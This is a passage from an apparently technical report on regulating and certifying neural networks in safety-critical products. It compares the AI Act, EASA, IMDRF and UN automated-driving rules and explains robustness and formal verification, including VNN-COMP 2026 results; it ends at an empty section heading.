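Certification bodies already audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. As in the audit of a carmaker's safety management, the auditor examines procedures and doesn't have to test the network itself.

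Suppose the maker of the hospital camera sells two versions, one that misses 1% of falls and one that misses 20%. The maker's procedures and certificate are the same for both, so a hospital cannot use the certificate to tell which version misses fewer falls.

Accreditors treat auditing management systems and certifying products as different kinds of work. According to Jacobs and colleagues, bodies that audit management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, while bodies that certify products follow ISO/IEC 17065. The European association of accreditors recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for notified bodies under the AI Act, because they examine technical documentation as well as management systems. A body competent to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore lack the skills to judge a neural network.

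### General documents on the network itself

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, deals more directly with the network. It covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. A network may perform the safety function, as when it detects a person and stops a robot arm. Conventional equipment may keep an AI-controlled machine safe, for example with a light barrier that cuts the power whatever the network does. Or engineers may use AI as a tool to design a conventional safety function. For each, the report describes the relevant properties, risk factors and available methods. Nobody can be certified against it, because it is a technical report, a type of ISO document that contains information but no requirements.

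Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to change that. It has the same scope but is divided into three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, although it needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If the requirements are specific enough, TS 22440 could become the closest thing to a technical standard for networks in any safety-related system.

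Some organisations offer voluntary certification in the meantime. The French testing laboratory LNE runs a programme with criteria for ethics, safety, transparency and privacy, and the engineering association IEEE runs another for AI-related processes. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues point out that both programmes describe processes in detail but are vague about how to test a system. They had a reason to find fault because they were building a competing scheme, but their work shows what a more specific scheme involves.

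A team from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the Swiss certification company CertX reviewed 38 regulations and standards and drew from them more than 230 objectives and about 250 means of compliance. Developers use the team's scheme to get from a legal requirement to an objective, and from there to a measurement. For example, the law may require a network that classifies pictures of skin lesions to be reliable. One objective is then to verify the network throughout its operational design domain, and a suitable method is to add noise to the pictures or change their brightness and measure how much accuracy drops.

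This is much more useful to an engineer than a statement of principles. But Denzel and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows how well such methods work outside the laboratory, because researchers usually test them on idealised data. A measurement also needs a pass mark. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84% in dim light, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable for a skin clinic, and a carmaker would have to decide separately.

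### Process, properties or argument?

A general process would also need agreement on what counts as evidence. Regulators could check whether the developer followed prescribed steps, whether the product has certain properties, or whether the developer can argue convincingly that the product is safe.

DO-178C and EASA's learning assurance mainly prescribe steps for developers to follow. The main advantage of this approach is consistency, because a developer knows in advance what to produce, and two assessors who look for the same record of who labelled the pictures will normally agree on whether it exists. The main objection is that the steps are only indirect evidence of safety. Decades of experience suggest that careful specification, review and testing lead to reliable conventional software, but nobody has comparable experience with the steps prescribed for networks. A developer could follow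 all of them and still produce a network that fails to detect people in wheelchairs.

The FAA introduced the Overarching Properties as an alternative to DO-178C. They set requirements for the result of development rather than the steps. The three properties are intent (the behaviour is defined correctly), correctness (the product matches the definition) and acceptability (anything in the product beyond the definition is not dangerous).

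The pedestrian detector would fail on intent if the developers defined a pedestrian as a person standing upright, which leaves out wheelchair users. It would fail on correctness if the network missed people in the rain. It would fail on acceptability if the network had also learned to brake for life-size figures on posters, which could cause a collision when a lorry is following close behind.

The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on how engineers build the product. The same three properties make sense in any sector, whether the product uses hand-written code, a trained network, or a technology not yet invented. The main objection, which Tambon and colleagues raise, is that there is no clear checklist. An assessor has to judge whether a definition is "complete", and a second assessor may disagree. Intent is especially difficult for pedestrians, since nobody can write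 the full definition. Industry had not widely adopted the approach when Tambon and colleagues wrote, and the attempt by GE researchers to reach level A with it is still research.

A safety case lets the developer choose the claims and the evidence. AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, adapts the safety case to machine learning. The developer starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle and derives requirements for what the network must do to control them. The developer then has to justify the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the vehicle. For each stage, AMLAS provides a template for the argument and a list of the documents that should support it.

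In a safety case for a car that must detect a person 40 metres away, the developer might claim that the training data are adequate and support this with counts of pictures by distance, light and clothing. A reviewer who finds no reflective jackets in the counts knows which claim to challenge, and this is the main strength of a safety case. The format also suits several sectors, since the top claim can state whatever level of risk the sector accepts.

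The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. A company can fill in every template with weak evidence and describe it confidently, and only a skilled reviewer will notice. Good safety cases also take a lot of work, even for a demonstrator like SMIRK.

In practice, the three approaches overlap more than their supporters suggest. AMLAS prescribes steps for building a safety case, and UL 4600 provides a long checklist for one. A sensible general process would probably use a safety case for the overall argument and require prescribed records so that reviewers can compare products. The Overarching Properties could serve as the safety case's top-level claims.

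Engineers lack a good way to find out what a network does in conditions they haven't listed, and changing the format of the evidence doesn't give them one. If nobody has thought of reflective jackets, for example, they will be missing from the list of data parameters, the foreseeable operating conditions and the claims in the safety case.

### How much error is acceptable?

Even a perfect test for networks would not settle what score to require. On US roads, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, or every 2.7 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Aviation rules allow a failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than once in a billion hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the aviation limit applies to each failure condition separately and an airliner carries many people. Still, a self-driving car could be safer than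 the average driver and fall far short of the standard for flight controls.

Medicine is different again because the alternative to the network may be no examination. If 1,000 people have an eye disease and only half ever visit a specialist, specialists who detect 95% of the cases they see will find 475. A network in ordinary doctors' surgeries that detects only 87% of the cases it examines but reaches 80% of the people will find 696, so it helps more patients despite being less accurate. This argument doesn't apply to an airliner, because its passengers would otherwise fly with conventional equipment that already meets the limit.

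Sectors tolerate different levels of risk, so a general process can't set one acceptable miss rate for all of them. It could include a common method for setting the rate, based on the harm from a mistake, the chance that something else catches it, and what people would do without the system. Assurance levels in aviation work roughly this way, and nothing about the method is specific to aviation. Differing tolerance of risk is a much weaker reason for sectors to use different methods of measurement.

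### Do models change too fast for standards?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of its rules for high-risk systems will start to apply in 2028. In between, large language models became so important that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU added a chapter on general-purpose AI. A standard that specifies particular network designs or testing tools could easily be out of date by the time it is published.

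Rapid technical change is a smaller obstacle to writing standards than it seems. The networks that companies want to put into aircraft and medical devices are often frozen image classifiers of a kind that has existed for more than a decade. Most of the gaps that engineers listed for them in 2021 remain open, so few new solutions have made the committees' drafts out of date. Change is a bigger problem after approval, because the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the company specified in advance don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's update plans. Repeated assessment could be expensive for a company that retrains a frozen network every few months.

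### Scarce assessors and secret data

An assessor for the hospital camera should understand patient monitoring, image recognition and statistics, but few people understand all three. The Omnibus reflects this by using two sets of codes to describe what notified bodies are competent to assess. One set covers the law on the product, such as medical devices or lifts, and the other covers the type of AI, such as systems that process images. A body needs to cover both to assess the camera. Existing notified bodies may start assessing AI in the products they already cover under certain conditions, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

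The shortage of specialists is an argument both for and against a general process. If every sector develops its own method, each needs its own specialists, and there aren't enough of them. But a single process introduced quickly would create a queue at the few competent bodies, or bring in assessors who can do little more than read the paperwork.

Secrecy makes it harder for anyone to learn how to certify neural networks. Denzel and colleagues designed their tools to run on a company's own computers because many companies fear losing ownership of their data if they use outside services. Their industrial partners also asked to stay anonymous. FAA issue papers and some of the test results that the FDA receives are confidential too. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, especially where the data show patients. But it means that a rail assessor can't study how an aviation authority judged a similar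 network, and researchers can't check whether approved networks performed as well in service as the tests predicted. Without such comparisons, it is hard to know which requirements belong in a general process.

### The risk of certifying too early

A certificate changes how people behave. A hospital that buys a certified camera may send fewer nurses to check on patients, which makes any mistake by the camera more dangerous. If the certificate is based on methods that don't work, patients could be worse off than with no certificate.

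Jacobs and colleagues also warn that passing a conformity assessment "will, in many cases, not permit the conclusion" that a system meets all mandatory safety requirements. They add that the CE mark, which shows that a product may be sold in the EU, doesn't protect a company from liability. Few buyers will know these limits, and the danger that they will misread a certificate is greatest now, while certificates for management are available but harmonised standards for accuracy and robustness are not.

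Cars with neural networks are already on the road, so waiting for a general certificate also leaves buyers dependent on what the manufacturer chooses to tell them. A narrow certificate would be better than either a broad one or none. It could state, for example, that an independent body measured a camera system's miss rate at under 2% indoors, in normal hospital lighting, with the bed no more than five metres from the camera. A nurse could act on that information, though it is less reassuring than the word "certified".

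### Should each sector keep its own process?

The case for separate processes is strong. Safety is a property of the whole system, and people in each sector know their own systems. An aviation authority knows what a crew can do in the ten seconds after a false warning, and a rail assessor knows how long a train takes to stop. Sector regulators also have legal powers, accident records and working relationships with manufacturers that a new AI authority would take many years to build. Separate processes also limit the damage from mistakes, because car regulators can try something else if EASA's approach to learning assurance turns out badly.

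One argument for a general process is that much of the work has little to do with the sector. Checking labels, keeping test data separate from training data, measuring how accuracy falls in poor light and recording changes to the network are much the same for a brake and a hospital camera. A small company that has to present this evidence in four formats to four authorities may seek approval from only one. Sectors also differ in how well their rules deal with machine learning. Jacobs and colleagues note that the machinery rules require outside assessment for machine learning that performs safety functions, but only where its behaviour keeps evolving, and that most other product laws in their study have no comparable requirement.

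Conventional safety electronics show how a shared standard can coexist with sector-specific rules. IEC 61508 supplies common concepts and methods, which sectors adapt in standards such as ISO 26262, and each sector decides how much risk to accept and who gives approval. TS 22440 could play the same role for AI as IEC 61508 does for electronics. The EU is moving toward a similar arrangement in law, in which the AI Act sets common requirements and sectors such as aviation and machinery write them into their own rules.

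This division of labour looks better than a single certificate for all sectors. Regulators would share methods for examining data and networks, while people who understand the product would still decide what risk is acceptable. But this depends on having methods worth sharing. IEC 61508 could draw on engineering practice that already worked, whereas engineers are still working out the practice that a general standard for neural networks has to describe.

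## Which conditions are widely accepted, and how firm is the agreement?

Regulators in different sectors ask developers of neural networks for many of the same things but have no common way of checking the results. Six current texts give a fair picture of how far they agree. The AI Act, whose Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness, and ISO/IEC's report TR 5469 apply across sectors. EASA's proposed specifications cover aviation, while ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN's pair of rules for automated driving cover cars. The sixth text, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), contains ten principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include authorities from the United States, the EU, China, Japan and Brazil.

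The aviation row in the table below follows the summary that EASA gave Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026. The UN row draws on *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, and on later working papers.

| Text | Robustness | Uncertainty | Intended environment | Monitoring after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed framework | Robustness testing | Evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions | Safe and reliable function within the declared operational domain | Ways to detect drift in the data, degraded performance and unexpected behaviour |
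| AI Act, Article 15 and related articles | Resilience to errors, faults and manipulated inputs | Accuracy figures in the instructions, but no duty to report doubt about a single answer | Consistent performance, with data suited to the setting of use | A monitoring plan |
| IMDRF's principles | Reference standards that demonstrate robustness, if available | Attention to uncertainty in inputs, outputs and conditions of use | Tests in clinically relevant conditions | Monitoring in real-world use, with controls on retraining |
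| ISO/PAS 8800 | A property to consider when setting safety requirements | Analysis of errors that come from limits of the data or model | Data and tests that match the car's conditions of use | Measures during operation |
| UN rules for automated driving | A planned response to failures | A fallback when the car leaves its operational design domain | Simulation, track tests and real-world tests | Monitoring, with reports to the authority |
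| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Resilience to hostile inputs | Complex surroundings and vague specifications as risk factors | Changes in the data as a risk factor | Supervision of the network by a separate function |

All six texts in the table cover both conditions to some extent, but none yet places a binding duty on manufacturers. The AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. EASA's text is a proposal, the UN regulation has not entered into force, and the other three are voluntary.

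### The wording of the two conditions

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise inside the system or around it, and allows backup systems as a way to achieve this. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified that a model has "generalisation and robustness properties".

Model robustness appears only once in the medical principles, in the principle on reference standards. A reference standard is the answer that a test treats as correct, such as the joint verdict of three radiologists. Under this principle, developers should use accepted standards that demonstrate robustness, "if available". IMDRF comes closer to robustness under uncertainty in a different principle, where it expects developers to consider "uncertainty and variability in the device inputs, outputs, and clinical use conditions".

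For cars at least, the agreement is more about robust systems than robust networks, because the UN rules put the requirement on the vehicle. Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the engineer Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach technology-neutral. A carmaker therefore has to show that the car copes with a dirty camera lens, but it could do this with a radar or by slowing down, and the network itself might be quite fragile.

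The wording on real conditions is more similar across fields. Medical developers should test "during clinically relevant conditions", and aviation developers should show that the system functions safely within the declared operational domain. The UN rules on automated driving combine three kinds of testing with monitoring on the road. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will also audit the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

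IMDRF goes further than the others in considering how people use the device. It wants developers to assess the performance of the "human-AI team", including the danger that users rely on the device too much. A test on stored images would not reveal that danger.

None of these texts requires a network to perform well in conditions unlike its training. The accepted condition is only that developers should make the training data resemble the conditions of use, collect evidence in those conditions, and look out for differences that appear later. For example, nobody expects a network trained only in daylight to pass tests at night, so a carmaker that wants to add night driving has to collect night pictures, test at night and watch what happens afterwards.

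The medical principles are the most specific about keeping test data independent of training data. Developers should look for every possible source of dependence between the two, including shared patients, hospitals and equipment. Suppose a company trains its software on X-rays from four hospitals and tests it on different patients from the same four. The network could pass by relying on marks that those hospitals' machines leave on the images. A test at a fifth hospital would expose this, but IMDRF makes the extent of such external validation "proportionate to risk", so a low-risk product might never undergo one.

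### Three different problems called robustness

People use "robustness under uncertainty" for three problems that need different evidence. One is a disturbed input. For the pedestrian detector, a raindrop on the lens might distort the image of an ordinary pedestrian, or an attacker might put a sticker on the person's coat that causes the network to make an error. The network should give the same answer as it would without the raindrop or sticker, because the correct answer hasn't changed.

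Another problem is an unfamiliar input, such as a person in a carnival costume with a papier-mâché head. The picture itself is fine, but the training data contained nothing like it. A steady answer is not much use here, because the network has little basis for any answer. It would be better for the car to detect that the input is unfamiliar and slow down.

The right answer can also be uncertain for a familiar kind of picture. A low grey shape at the roadside at dusk could be a crouching child or a rubbish bin, and the training data contains both. The network's output needs to show that the chances are close to even, so that the car can brake gently or look again.

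A network can solve one of these problems and fail at another. One that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust to disturbance because its answer never changes, but it would kill people because it misses every pedestrian. Good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the network is right, doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour on unfamiliar inputs either. Suppose a detector gives 90% confidence on each of 1,000 pictures and is right on 900, so its calibration looks ideal. If 20 of the pictures show people in costume and it gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy is about 92% on the other 980 and zero on those 20, even though its stated confidence is the same for both groups.

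Among texts that deal with the network directly, agreement is firmest on disturbed inputs. Article 15 and TR 5469 both cover inputs manipulated to make a model fail. There is also an obvious way to test both ordinary and hostile disturbances, by disturbing some images and checking how the network responds.

Most of the texts deal with unfamiliar inputs indirectly, through the stated conditions of use. Under the UN rules, leaving the operational design domain is one of several events that can put an automated car into a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop. Working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs list collisions, faults and a failed handover to the driver as other such events. Limiting the domain helps in fog, because a car can measure visibility, but it doesn't help with the costume, because the weather, the road and the speed are all within the domain.

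The condition that a network should report its own uncertainty has the weakest support. IMDRF mentions uncertainty in outputs, and EASA, in its concept paper, expects a system to give its users some indication of how reliable an output is. But a company can meet Article 15 with a network that never reports uncertainty about an individual answer, provided its overall accuracy is appropriate and stated in the instructions. The UN rules let the manufacturer decide whether the route-planning software receives any measure of uncertainty from the software that detects people.

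### What to show, how to show it and how much is enough

The word "appropriate" is common in these texts. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". EASA's questions refer to an appropriate level of performance, and IMDRF calls for an appropriate level of ongoing monitoring. The UN rules use "unreasonable risk" similarly.

None of the six texts sets a maximum error rate for a network or names a test that every network must pass. Sidley notes that the UN draft contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Under the AI Act, the company chooses the measure of accuracy and declares the result. TR 5469 describes many methods but has no requirements.

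The UN drafters were removing numbers shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a list of late amendments to the global regulation, dated 10 June. One replaces provisional values in an annex with examples. Another makes it mandatory to record images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event, but the amended text would still not limit how often a car may fail to detect a pedestrian.

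There is no agreement on method either. Draft guidance on the UN's careful-driver benchmark, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, does not favour any one way of applying it. EASA is still looking for workable means of compliance. When it presented its framework in Asia, it recommended common questions and terminology but did not suggest that others copy its model unchanged.

Vague wording allows for sectors that tolerate different levels of risk, and it avoids a fixed test that developers would be tempted to train for. But it also lets companies cite the same principles for networks that perform very differently. Suppose two companies add blur to their test pictures, and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points for one network and 30 for the other. Both companies have carried out robustness testing, so an authority that wants to reject the second network has to find reasons outside the principles.

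IMDRF may soon provide some of the detail. Its April draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), links the ten principles to stages of a product's life and has an appendix with examples of common evaluation metrics. Agreed metrics would at least let a hospital compare two products, but they wouldn't establish which score is good enough.

### Do approved networks have to be explainable?

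An explanation might tell a user why the network gave a particular answer, or help an engineer find out what the network has learned overall. The texts differ on how much explanation they call for. IMDRF wants users to receive the basis for an output "to the extent possible", which gives developers a lot of room to provide less. EASA wants a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the main elements of its proposal. Under the AI Act, the people who deploy a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output. The UN rules require the car to tell its user immediately whether an attempt to switch on automated driving has worked, but this doesn't explain how the car drives.

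The best argument for explainability is probably that it helps investigators understand accidents. Japan raised this point in its October paper on end-to-end driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a car hits a cyclist and nobody can say why, the manufacturer can't show that its next version has fixed the problem. Explanations can also reveal that a network is right for the wrong reason, for example because it uses a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

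Sceptics reply that people accept many things they can't explain if the evidence is good. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

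Experiments partly support the sceptics. A popular kind of explanation is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and compared the heat maps before and after. Some methods produced nearly the same maps, even though the networks had lost everything they had learned. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, so they looked convincing but contained almost no information about the network. Maps from other methods did change, so the result is a reason to test explanations rather than give up on them.

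Both sides have a point because they usually have different readers in mind. A pilot with ten seconds to react has no time for a heat map and needs a warning that the system's output is uncertain. An investigator has months and can study recorded data and rerun the same network. A condition that specified who needs the explanation, and for what decision, would be much easier to agree on than explainability in general. Medical regulators have moved in this direction. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) records that the US, Canadian and British authorities issued separate principles on transparency in June 2024.

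### Should a network keep learning after approval?

The sectors disagree more openly about learning in service. According to a paper on AI in automotive safety, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated systems do not learn in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to verify, validate and have assessed again before sending the update to cars. The draft aviation standard also excludes networks that learn in service. Article 15, by contrast, expressly allows for systems that continue to learn, and IMDRF describes learning from real-world use as a possible way to improve a device.

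Supporters of continued learning can argue that a frozen network becomes outdated as the world changes. Electric scooters were rare on European streets in 2017 and common two years later. A detector frozen before then would have had few training examples of a person standing upright and moving at 20 km/h, and it would stay on the road while its replacement awaited approval. Monitoring is also less useful if the developer can't act quickly on the results.

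The opposing argument is that an approval covers the particular network an authority judged, and after a week of learning the car runs a different one. If 10,000 cars each learn from their own trips, there will soon be 10,000 different networks, and one car's good record will be little evidence of how another will perform. A network can also lose old abilities as it gains new ones.

Article 15 also addresses the danger of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose hospital software flags X-rays that may show a collapsed lung and learns only from radiologists' conclusions about the flagged ones. If it misses collapsed lungs in X-rays from portable machines, it never receives corrections for them. The software would become more accurate on the cases it already finds but would keep missing the ones from portable machines.

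Hardly anyone proposes that a pedestrian detector should adjust its weights while driving, so the practical dispute is narrower than it looks. Developers mostly want to retrain a network in batches and release it without waiting for a full approval. IMDRF's last principle calls for controls on retraining to prevent overfitting, bias and loss of performance, but doesn't specify who should check each new version. The FDA's update plans and the Dutch proposal for vehicles are two different answers. For a function that can kill someone, a frozen network with a fixed test for every new version seems safer and worth some delay.

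### Reasons to doubt that acceptance is wide

The six texts are not all independent of one another. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes the ten medical principles as practically identical to those that the US, British and Canadian regulators presented in 2021. EASA wrote its specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so the two texts agree on robustness partly for legal reasons. IMDRF also invites its readers to adopt practices from other sectors. A borrowed condition can still be right, but a sceptic could reasonably count only three or four independent sources among the table's six rows.

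The choice of texts also favours agreement. People who write about how to approve neural networks have usually decided that approval is possible, and robustness is an obvious requirement. Europe's railway software standard is a counterexample. It advises against machine learning in safety functions, so it doesn't need to specify how robust a network should be. Its drafters would presumably accept both conditions in principle, but they don't believe developers can meet them yet.

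Opposition from outside Europe and North America would be stronger evidence against wide acceptance, but there is little sign of it so far. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the representatives of China and Japan welcomed the UN drafts, and Australia's representative was pleased that they took account of his country, which doesn't issue type approvals. China prefers more detailed national rules, but this is a disagreement about how specific rules should be, and its rules could eventually supply some of the missing numbers. Many objections to Regulation 185 before the January deadline would be a reason to reconsider how widely the conditions are accepted.

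The US position is less clear. Its representative said in January that the country was proud of the work, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) later asked the public whether the requirements were feasible and whether they conflicted with US standards. Sidley expects that the country "almost certainly will not" turn the text into US regulations. US officials can support the conditions internationally without requiring manufacturers to meet them.

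Regulators' approvals are better evidence of how firm the agreement is than the principles they sign. The FDA helped write the 2021 medical principles, which say that testing should demonstrate performance in clinically relevant conditions. Yet the 2024 review in *Nature Medicine* found that many of the AI devices the agency has authorised have no published clinical validation. Many of those devices are older than the principles, and others may have unpublished evidence, so this doesn't prove that the agency ignores its principles. A refusal to approve a network because of weak evidence on robustness would show that regulators enforce that condition, but they seldom publish their refusals.

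## How can a network's robustness be demonstrated?

Developers can prove mathematically that a network's answer stays the same under every small change to a particular picture. For larger changes, such as fog, glare and dirt on the lens, the evidence still comes mainly from tests. An authority therefore has to check which network, pictures and changes a proof covers.

### Local robustness

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image network give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. An attacker could use one, but adversarial examples matter even without an attacker, because they mean that a high test score doesn't rule out mistakes on pictures almost identical to those in the test.

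Local robustness means that no such change exists within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a picture $x$:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{argmax}_j f_j(x') = \operatorname{argmax}_j f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } x'$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for answer $j$, and argmax gives the answer with the highest score. The distance $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the picture. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, then with $\varepsilon = 2/255$ each pixel can become up to two steps brighter or darker, independently of the others.

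The property is local because it concerns one picture. A carmaker that proves it for 10,000 test pictures has not proved it for the next picture the camera takes. The definition also doesn't require the network's answer to be correct, so researchers often count only the pictures on which a network is both correct and provably robust.

### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

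$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad m = h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$$

Suppose the network outputs "pedestrian" whenever the margin $m$ is positive. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, both neurons equal 0.5 and $m$ is 0.25. Proving robustness for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires showing that $m$ stays positive for every $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 and every $x_2$ from 0.4 to 0.6. Testing random points cannot prove this, although it could reveal a failure.

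Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ do too. The lowest possible margin is then $0.3 - 0.35 = -0.05$ and the highest is $0.7 - 0.15 = 0.55$. This range includes negative numbers, so the method can't establish whether the network is robust here.

The $-0.05$ is a false alarm. It combines $h_1 = 0.3$, which requires $x_1 = 0.9$, with $h_2 = 0.7$, which requires $x_1 = 1.1$. An exact analysis keeps track of this connection. Both neurons are positive throughout the range, so

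$$m = (x_1 - x_2) - 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 0.5\,x_1 - 1.5\,x_2 + 0.5$$

This is smallest at $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, where $m = 0.05$. The margin therefore stays positive, which proves that the decision is stable. For $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the inputs $x_1 = 0.85$ and $x_2 = 0.65$ are a counterexample because they give $m = -0.05$.

Interval arithmetic is an incomplete method. Any proof it finds is valid, but it may fail to find one for a robust network. Given enough time, a complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample. Many complete tools use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and applies a fast incomplete method to each. Splitting the range of inputs above into four equal squares lets interval arithmetic prove robustness in three of them. In the fourth, its lower limit is exactly 0, and cutting that square in half completes the proof.

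Splitting input ranges quickly produces too many parts to check. Halving the range of two inputs gives four parts, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving them all gives $2^{3072}$ parts. For large networks, tools usually split on neurons instead. A neuron whose input could be either positive or negative creates two cases, so 30 such neurons create over a billion combinations. The number of these neurons grows with the size of the network and the size of the disturbance. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Good bounds often let a tool discard most combinations without examining them, so practical results are much better than the worst case.

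### What verification tools can handle

Tool developers compare their programs in a yearly competition. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 24 sets of tasks in the regular track, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 93.8%.

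That figure makes verification look easier than it is. Nearly a third of the tasks concern two tiny networks that filter text, and without them the share of tasks solved falls to 90.9%. A task also counts as solved if the verifier finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 tasks, 59% of the total, and disproved it in 1,182. The table shows its results on seven sets of tasks.

| What the networks do | Parameters (weights and biases) | Average time limit | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
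|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter text | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Recognise objects in a room when the camera moves | 466,000–7.4 million | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognise 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognise ten kinds of object with a small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
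| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognise everyday objects in large pictures | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, partly because some of its tasks allow only a few pixels to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than $\max(0, \cdot)$. More than a third of the transformer tasks remained undecided, even with disturbances of just $1/255$.

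The traffic-sign results are more worrying for carmakers. Two of the three networks recognise over 95% of ordinary German test signs, yet no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. The disturbances ranged from 1 to 15 brightness steps per pixel. These networks have unusual weights, limited mostly to $+1$ and $-1$, so the result may not apply to other networks that recognise traffic signs.

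The set of tasks closest to pedestrian detection uses a simplified version of YOLO, a popular object detector, on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. A task counts as proved if at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the same object, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 tasks. A car's camera typically produces hundreds of times as many pixels, and a car's detector must also put the box in the right place.

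Verification is already practical for networks that read a limited number of sensors. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the life of aircraft parts as a realistic example of future avionics, and several tools solved all 62 verification tasks. Besides robustness, some tasks check that the predicted life changes in the expected direction as the measurements change, which is close to an ordinary engineering requirement.

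Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that classifies 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the answer was correct and α,β-CROWN could prove it stable under changes of $2/255$. A network of the same design trained for changes of $8/255$ is correct on only 57.2% of the pictures, and both correct and provably stable on 35.5%. A carmaker would make its detector less safe if it gave up that much accuracy in ordinary traffic to gain a proof about tiny changes.

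### Can verification tools be wrong?

Verification tools have bugs. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. It recorded none from the second-place tool, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A clean record is limited evidence that a tool's proofs are correct, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, far more than the overall winner. The designers of those tasks had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to expose, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere. An authority shouldn't rely on such a result without a second check. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool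 to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it, which would be a much better basis for certification.

Rounding is also a problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic but the computer in the vehicle rounds numbers. A proof for the trained model may therefore not hold for the inference model, and developers who compress the network after the proof should repeat it.

### Randomised smoothing

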